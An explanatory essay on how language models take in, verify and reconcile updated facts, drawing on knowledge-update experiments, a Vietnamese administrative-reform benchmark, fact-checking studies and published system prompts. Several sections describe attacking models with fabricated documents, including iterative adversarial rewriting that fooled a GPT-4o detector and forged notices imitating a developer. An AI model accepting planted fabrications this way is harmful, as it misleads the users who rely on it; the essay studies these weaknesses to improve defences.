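Training on an update can also leave a model inconsistent. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compared generating a fact ("What is the cure for this disease?") with verifying one ("Is this drug the cure?"). The researchers invented 150 facts that no model could have seen before and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each one.

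The models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to generate the earlier ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A model that has seen only a little text about a recent change may therefore recognise the new chief executive's name when a user suggests it, yet give the old name when asked who runs the company.

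The researchers then replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. Afterward, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify each answer separately, they often confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

Some of that may be reasonable. One of the training sentences has the form "A cure for [disease] is [drug]", and a disease can have two cures. Confirming two current teams for one baseball player would be a clearer error.

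Real updates make this error more likely because they seldom mention the fact they replace. A story about Soto's signing may mention his old club, but hundreds of later game reports just call him a Mets outfielder. To conclude that he no longer plays for the Padres, a model has to combine those reports with the rule that a player has one team at a time. It can learn to predict the new reports without applying that rule to what it learned earlier.

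Davidson and colleagues made a real-world comparison using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song had held a given position in a given week. The odds that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected a song were about 40% lower if it had held the position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. A general tendency to say yes can't explain this difference, since it would apply to the random songs too.

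The chart is weaker evidence about updates than the controlled experiment. Gemini 3 Flash confused a song with the following week's about as often as with the previous week's, which looks more like a failure to distinguish neighbouring dates than an old fact persisting after it was replaced. GPT-5.4, however, confused songs more often with those from past weeks.

A developer checking whether a new fact has replaced an old one in a model should test both, because a model that outputs "yes" to "Does Soto play for the Mets?" may also output "yes" to "Does Soto play for the Padres?"

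### From 34 provinces to one address

Vietnam's 2025 reform is a good test of whether models work out the consequences of a real change. It merged the provinces into 34 and replaced 10,035 local units, or wards, with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* tested 67 models and found that at least 20 knew about the reform, meaning they could name the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses when the question mentioned it.

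Without that reminder, most of the 20 models did badly. GPT-6 correctly named the successor of all 29 provinces that had merged into one with a different name, including Ho Chi Minh City as the successor of Bình Dương. Yet when asked which province a ward in one of those provinces belonged to, it gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. The same was true of 13 other models. They usually failed to make the one-step inference that if Bình Dương is now part of Ho Chi Minh City, its wards are too.

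The models could usually take that step when prompted. Eight of the 20 always gave the new province when the question mentioned the reform, and six did when it gave only a date. They had the knowledge but didn't use it by default. Similarly, some models can state the current year but use verb tenses that imply a different one.

Part of this may come from a reasonable reading of the question, because an address that names an abolished district suggests the question is about the old map. When the question used the ward's new name, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

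Models were much less accurate about the wards themselves. Even when the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct new ward 65% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 46% and GPT-6 40%. Four other models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, named the correct new province for 68% to 84% of wards but the correct new ward for at most 4%. Some models returned many empty answers, so these figures may understate their knowledge.

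*ViAdminShift* treats the new wards as consequences of the reform, but nobody could work them out from the headline, because the government decided ward by ward which ones to merge and what to call them. If a model gets the province wrong, it has failed to use what it knows, but it may get the ward wrong because it never learned the new one.

Some models overapplied the change. Some wards belonged to provinces that had kept their names, so the old answer was still correct. When the question gave a date or mentioned the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province, which lowered the models' accuracy on this group by 18 to 21 percentage points.

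### A document read once

A document in the context doesn't change the model's weights, so any belief it produces lasts only while the text, or something saved from it, is in the context. Its influence can still be strong. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model a detailed account of a false claim as a web search result, and the model often accepted it despite having contrary knowledge. Search results had more influence than system prompts. A search result giving the true account also substantially weakened claims that the researchers had implanted with 40,000 documents.

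If a model accepts a claim but doesn't draw its consequences, a false update does less damage and a true one is less useful. A model that wrongly believes Soto has joined the White Sox will name the wrong team for him, but might still describe the White Sox outfield correctly. A model that correctly learns of his move to the Mets might still tell a fan to go to San Diego to see him play at home.

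A model's failure to draw consequences from a claimed change is poor protection against fabrication. The prompted models in *Believe It or Not* used false claims in code and cost estimates, and their prompts came from detailed accounts that included some of the implications. A forger can likewise spell out the consequences that matter to the deception, while someone reporting real news usually leaves the reader to infer most of them. The failure may therefore do more harm with genuine updates than it prevents with fabricated ones.

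It also doesn't help much that a model is easily talked out of a claim in its prompt. The model in the Kansas example returned to a correct memory of the vote when it gave up the claim. But if a user talks a model out of a true report about something after its cutoff, the model can only go back to an outdated answer or say that it doesn't know.

Supplying a document about the specific fact is a more dependable way to convey a true update. In *ViAdminShift*, small models with no knowledge of Vietnam's reform answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly when given the relevant new passage. When they received the old and new passages together, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, compared with at most 5% for five models that had learned of the reform in training. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the gap.

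## How can a genuine update be told from a fabricated one, and what should a model say when it cannot tell?

The best way to tell a genuine update from a fabricated one is to find evidence that the document's author could not have written, such as a club's announcement or match reports from several newspapers. Cues inside the document are weaker evidence, because anyone who can invent a change can also describe it convincingly. A model that can't look for outside evidence should usually give both the fact it remembers and the fact the document claims, with a date for each.

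A cue that accompanies genuine and fabricated updates equally often is worthless, even if it makes a document look more trustworthy.

### Good writing and a plausible story

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Fake News from Adversarial Feedback*, tested how well language models could spot false news with and without a search tool. They began with thousands of claims from the American fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact.

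On old Snopes claims, GPT-4o separated true from false almost perfectly without searching, probably because its training data included the claims and the verdicts. It did worse on claims from around its training cutoff and later, but recovered when the researchers added Google results. Some of that recovery may have come from results that contained a fact-checker's verdict.

On PolitiFact, models without search were better at spotting more recent false claims, even those made after the models' cutoffs. RoBERTa, a small model with far less knowledge of the world, showed the same trend after the researchers trained it for the task. The researchers read some of the false claims and found that the recent ones were more sensational. Paraphrasing the claims didn't remove the trend, so the models probably relied more on content than on wording, and this cue helps only when the false claims are exaggerated.

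Chen and colleagues then produced false stories that were harder to spot. They took 431 NBC News stories from March 2024, after the cutoffs of all the models tested, and told GPT-4o to add "believable factual errors". In each round it wrote eight versions of a story. A detector, also based on GPT-4o but given related news articles, picked the most plausible version and explained what was wrong with it. GPT-4o used the explanation to write the next round.

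The table shows how well two models separated the true stories from the false ones. The score is the percentage of the time a model rates a random true story as more plausible than a random false one, so guessing would give 50.

| Evidence available | GPT-4o, first version | GPT-4o, final version | Llama 3.1, first version | Llama 3.1, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 48.8 | 60.5 | 54.0 |
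| News archive | 82.4 | 64.9 | 81.3 | 67.4 |
| Google results | 93.1 | 86.1 | 93.1 | 86.6 |

Without outside evidence, both models were close to guessing even on the first versions of the stories. The researchers checked 100 of the final stories using Google, without seeing the labels, and were right 99% of the time. So the evidence was available, although the researchers had the advantage of knowing how the false stories had been made.

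These models are old now. The newer ones in *One Fabrication Is Enough* did get some information from the text alone, but they also flagged almost half of the genuine passages.

One story shows how a forger can get past a check against known facts. The original reported a low turnout in Iran's parliamentary election, the first since the 2022 protests over headscarf laws. An early version moved the election to Saudi Arabia. The detector rated it 2.06 out of 10 for plausibility, with the explanation that the Saudi king appoints the country's assembly. A later version moved the election back to Iran but gave fuel prices as the cause of the protests, and scored 3.52. Another changed the day of the vote from Friday to Saturday and linked the protests to the collapse of a building. It scored 9.17, even though the detector's explanation mentioned both errors.

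Checking whether a story fits known facts mainly catches careless forgeries, and it also casts doubt on some true stories. Without search, the true NBC stories averaged 7.8 out of 10, but some scored as low as 3.3. Reports that a model rated implausible included one about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and one about the White House replying to a *Sesame Street* character on inflation.

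Detail is a poor sign of truth too, since the rewritten stories were usually longer than the originals. But details give a reader something to check, such as the date of a signing or the length of a contract. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* proposes sorting each checkable claim in a document into corroborated, contradicted or unresolved, and not letting the corroborated claims make up for the others. This rule is sensible because most of what a good forgery says is true. Every version in Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, had to keep more than 60% of the wording it started from.

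### The source's record

A publisher's track record is better evidence than its writing style, provided the model knows who the publisher is. A news agency's name at the start of a passage doesn't prove that the agency published it, because anyone can type the name. The web address supplied by a search tool is harder to fake, although forgers can register a similar address or break into a real account.

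A source's record should also cover the same kind of claim as the one being checked. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* criticises search engines for rating a source by its type of website alone. For a question about how often to take ibuprofen, a physician may be as reliable as a city's health commission but get a lower rating. A baseball club is an excellent source on its own signings but an ordinary one on another club's. The paper's framework judges less established publishers partly by their qualifications and past credibility, which are reasonable signals. It also considers the size and engagement of their audience, which a forger can buy.

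If an outlet has been right in 95 of its last 100 reports of player transfers, its next one has about a 95% chance of being right. That figure already reflects how rarely players move, so a model shouldn't lower it again for that reason. But the figure applies to an average report, and a false one posted by a forger who briefly takes over the outlet's account would seem just as reliable.

### Independent reports

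A second report is strong evidence only if its author didn't rely on the first. In the earlier example of a new chief executive, a report was 90 times as likely to appear if the change had happened as if it hadn't. Two independent reports would together multiply the odds by 8,100.

Now let c be the chance that the second outlet copies whatever the first one publishes. If it doesn't copy, it reports a real change 90% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, as before. The second report then multiplies the odds by

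(c + (1 − c) × 0.9) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.01)

This is 90 when c is zero, about 8 when c is 10%, and about 1.9 when c is 50%. Even a small chance of copying removes most of the second report's value. A model should therefore put more effort into tracing the second report's origin than into finding a third and a fourth.

New interviews, photographs or documents suggest that a reporter did some independent work, while a shared mistake suggests copying. Different wording is weak evidence of independent reporting now that a language model can rewrite an article in seconds.

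Search systems may also discard the evidence needed to judge whether sources are independent. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* recommends merging overlapping information from different documents to save space in the context. This removes copies, but it can also combine the reports of two reporters who separately confirmed a signing. A system that merges such reports should at least record who confirmed what.

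### Official notices and missing reports

For some facts, the best evidence of a change is a notice from whoever has the authority to make it, such as a league that registers transfers or a regulator that approves drug labels. A good notice also includes what it replaces and the date the change takes effect. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, this information helped large models handle outdated recommendations.

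Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about the suspension of two other models. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the events if asked, and to look for newer information when it can search, because the situation may have changed. It also warns in the prompt that users can add text to their messages that claims to come from Anthropic. Anyone can imitate the wording of an official notice, so its credibility depends on the channel it arrives through. A model that reads about a notice on an unfamiliar page should look for it on the issuer's own website, without relying on a link from that page.

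A lack of reports can also be evidence that an update is fabricated. The detector's output for the Saudi version of the election story pointed out that the related articles didn't mention a Saudi election, although major outlets would probably have covered one. This reasoning works well for a famous player's transfer, but badly for changes that few people would report, such as a reserve goalkeeper's transfer. A forger can get around it by choosing such a change.

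### Working out why sources disagree

A search often returns documents that contradict each other. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that the right answer depends on the reason for the disagreement. They collected 458 questions with about nine search results each, and had trained annotators sort them into five types:

| Type | Example | Answer it calls for | Questions |
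|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give one clear answer | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Present the views neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest information; mentioning the old is optional | 62 |
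| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source | 5 |

Five models named the right type for 53% to 65% of the questions. Telling a model the right type made it follow the recommended approach more often, by an average of 24 percentage points.

Little of that gain seems to come from questions about updates. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, telling the model the correct type raised the share from 36.2% to 87.9% on conflicting opinions, but only from 74.2% to 80.3% on outdated information and misinformation combined. When this model went wrong on outdated information, it often hedged or listed several answers instead of giving the newest one.

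Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation, and they suggest this is because search engines keep most of it out of the top ten results. If so, false reports are rare enough in ordinary searches that a model can accept most claims that an everyday fact has changed. But the questions came from existing collections and weren't chosen as likely targets for forgery.

The five types also don't settle the hardest case. Suppose several older pages say that Juan Soto plays for the Mets and one newer page says he has joined the White Sox. The answer is the White Sox if the older pages are outdated, but the Mets if the newer page is misinformation. The documents could look the same either way, so a model needs evidence from outside them to choose the type.

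### Sorting conflicts without a language model

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (October 2026) tried to identify the type of conflict more cheaply with 11 decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On 406 of Cattan and colleagues' questions, these models chose the right type 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.0% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

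The decision models cost at most $0.41 per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers also tried sending Gemini only the quarter of questions on which a decision model was least confident. For eight of the 11 decision models, the combined accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's alone, at 25% to 37% of the cost. There were too few questions to rule out a loss of a few points in accuracy.

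Khatri and colleagues removed all the publication dates, then separately added a ranking of the sources by age. Neither change significantly affected any decision model's accuracy. They think the models recognise outdated sources from conflicting values and from phrases such as "former" and "as of", but a forger can easily write a phrase like "former Padres outfielder". Still, ignoring dates is less of a mistake when recognising outdated sources than when answering the question, because a model can recognise that a number has changed over time without knowing which page is newest.

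The collection had so few cases of misinformation that the researchers made some by taking 96 questions whose sources agreed and changing one source for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged misinformation in 52.1% of the altered sets of sources and 3.1% of the unaltered ones. The decision models flagged it in 7.3% to 66.7% of the altered sets, and the one with the highest rate also flagged it in 17.7% of the unaltered sets.

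The decision models' probabilities distinguished altered sets from unaltered ones better than these labels suggest. Ten of the 11 models assigned a higher probability of misinformation to a random altered set than to a random unaltered one at least 75% of the time. A developer could therefore catch more false sources by acting on a lower probability, but would also get more false alarms. The test was fairly easy, because the other sources hadn't been altered. When an invented transfer is first reported, there may be no unaltered sources to compare the reports with.

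It is less certain that better sorting leads to better answers. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct type raised the share of its answers that handled outdated information properly from 72.7% to 87.3%. With types that Gemini 2.5 Flash had predicted itself, the share of good answers across all questions rose by 3.7 points according to one AI judge, but a second judge found no significant gain.

### Four possible responses

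When a model reads a claim that a fact has recently changed, it can accept the claim, refuse to answer, search for corroboration, or report both the fact it remembers and the one claimed.

**Accepting** the claim gives the user a short, useful answer. This makes sense when the fact changes often and the source is good, as with an ordinary news report of a new chief executive. The model should still name the source so the user can judge it.

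**Refusing** avoids spreading a false claim, but it also leaves the user without the old information. It is most useful when a wrong answer could do serious harm. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes such a rule for over-the-counter children's medicines. When Claude can search, it should find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a dose from memory.

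Searching takes time and money, but it is the only response that gives the model more evidence. It is usually worthwhile when the claim matters and the model has a search tool.

When a model can't search, its best default is to report both the fact it learned in training and the one it has been given. It might answer: "My information from 2023 is that Soto plays for the Padres. Your article from March 2025 says he has joined the Mets. I can't check that, but players often change teams, so my information may well be out of date." The user then knows how old each fact is and which is more likely to be right.

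Without that last part, the answer could mislead. In the ordinary-news example, the new chief executive named in the document had an 84% chance of being right and the remembered one had a 5% chance, so it would be wrong to present them as equally likely. Both facts can also be wrong, as with the White Sox article.

An agent that has to act can't always report both facts. If a user asks it to buy tickets to see Soto play at home, it has to choose a city. It should check first, or ask the user before paying for something it can't cancel.

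### What developers tell their models

Anthropic instructs Claude to do something close to reporting both facts when a claim is about events after its cutoff. According to the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5, Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims it can't verify without search". For questions about current events, it should give its latest information, mention that this may be outdated, and suggest a web search. Anthropic's earlier 2026 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have similar wording.

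These rules come from the published prompts, which Anthropic uses only in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on.

A model that followed the rule would not have told users that Maduro's capture didn't happen. But the rule treats all unverified claims alike, whether a company has routinely changed its chief executive or a country has moved its capital overnight. The Opus 5 prompt also tells Claude to answer as a highly informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from today. If that person read in a reliable newspaper that a company had a new chief executive, they would probably believe it. Claude could follow both instructions by saying that the claim is probably true but that it hasn't checked.

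Anthropic's earlier rules put more emphasis on avoiding denials. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates* describes a change to the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. The old version told Claude never to imply that events were unverified rumours, and the new one banned it from calling events "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". The change made false denials less likely, but it also ruled out "unverified", often the most accurate word for something a model cannot check. By Claude Sonnet 4.5, the prompt had Claude search automatically when someone asked about current news.

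Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* gives more weight to documents. It warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the context contradicts that data, and suggests telling the model that the context is the only source of truth. This works well for a company's own staff records, where the developer has good reason to trust every entry, but on the open web it would make the model accept any forgery it found.

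The guide also warns against broad instructions such as "do not guess" or "do not infer", because the model may follow them so strictly that it fails at basic logic. This could be a problem for genuine updates, since a model has to infer most of their consequences.

Google's templates for Gemini 3 Flash, as reproduced by the website Tabbit, include the model's knowledge cutoff, the line "Remember it is 2026 this year", and an instruction to use the current date in search queries. This should help the model avoid searching for last year's news, as long as the application keeps the year up to date.

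### Checking Soto's move

Suppose it is April 2025 and a model's cutoff is the end of 2024. A user provides an article from March 2025 saying that Soto has joined the White Sox, and asks which team he plays for. A sound procedure would be:

1. **Compare the dates.** The claimed move falls between the cutoff and today, so the model's memory can't count against it.
2. **Consider the kind of fact.** Players change teams, so the claim could easily be true.
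3. **Look for an official record.** The model searches for the White Sox roster and the league's list of transactions. Soto isn't on the White Sox roster, but he is on the Mets'.
4. **Look for consequences.** The season has started, so match reports should mention him. Reports on several Mets games do, and reports on White Sox games don't. The reporters watched different games, so they are unlikely to have copied one another.
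5. **Answer with a date.** The model says that Soto plays for the Mets as of April 2025, and that neither the White Sox roster nor recent match reports support the article.

The first two steps would have been the same for an article that correctly named the Mets. A model without search should therefore express about the same confidence in either article, unless it knows something about their sources.

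### Where the procedure fails

Suppose twenty websites repeat the White Sox story. A model that counts each one as independent will assign a probability near 1 to a claim that one person invented. Game reports would expose the mistake for a star like Soto, but a minor-league player might have no such coverage. If an editor then updates the player's entry on a reference site from one of the copies, the false claim will appear to have an official record behind it.

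Some events are known from only one source. If a private company announces that its finance director has resigned, every news report may rely on that announcement. The lack of independent confirmation is then no reason for doubt, because a true announcement would lack it too. More searching won't help, so the model should attribute the claim to the company and consider whether the company has a reason to lie. It can usually accept that the director resigned, but it should be more cautious about the company's explanation.

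Independent confirmation of real news takes time, so the lack of a second report in the first hour is only weak evidence that a claim is false. Suppose 30% of genuine stories of a certain size have a second, independent report within an hour and 99% have one within a day, while false stories never get one. If a claim starts out 95% likely to be true, that probability falls to about 93% if the model finds no second report after an hour, and to about 16% if it still finds none after a day.

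For breaking news, a model needs the hour a story appeared as well as the date. It should say when it last checked and search again if the user returns to the subject. Early reports of a resignation may name the wrong successor, so a model can reasonably accept within the first hour that an official has resigned, but wait for a formal announcement before naming the replacement.
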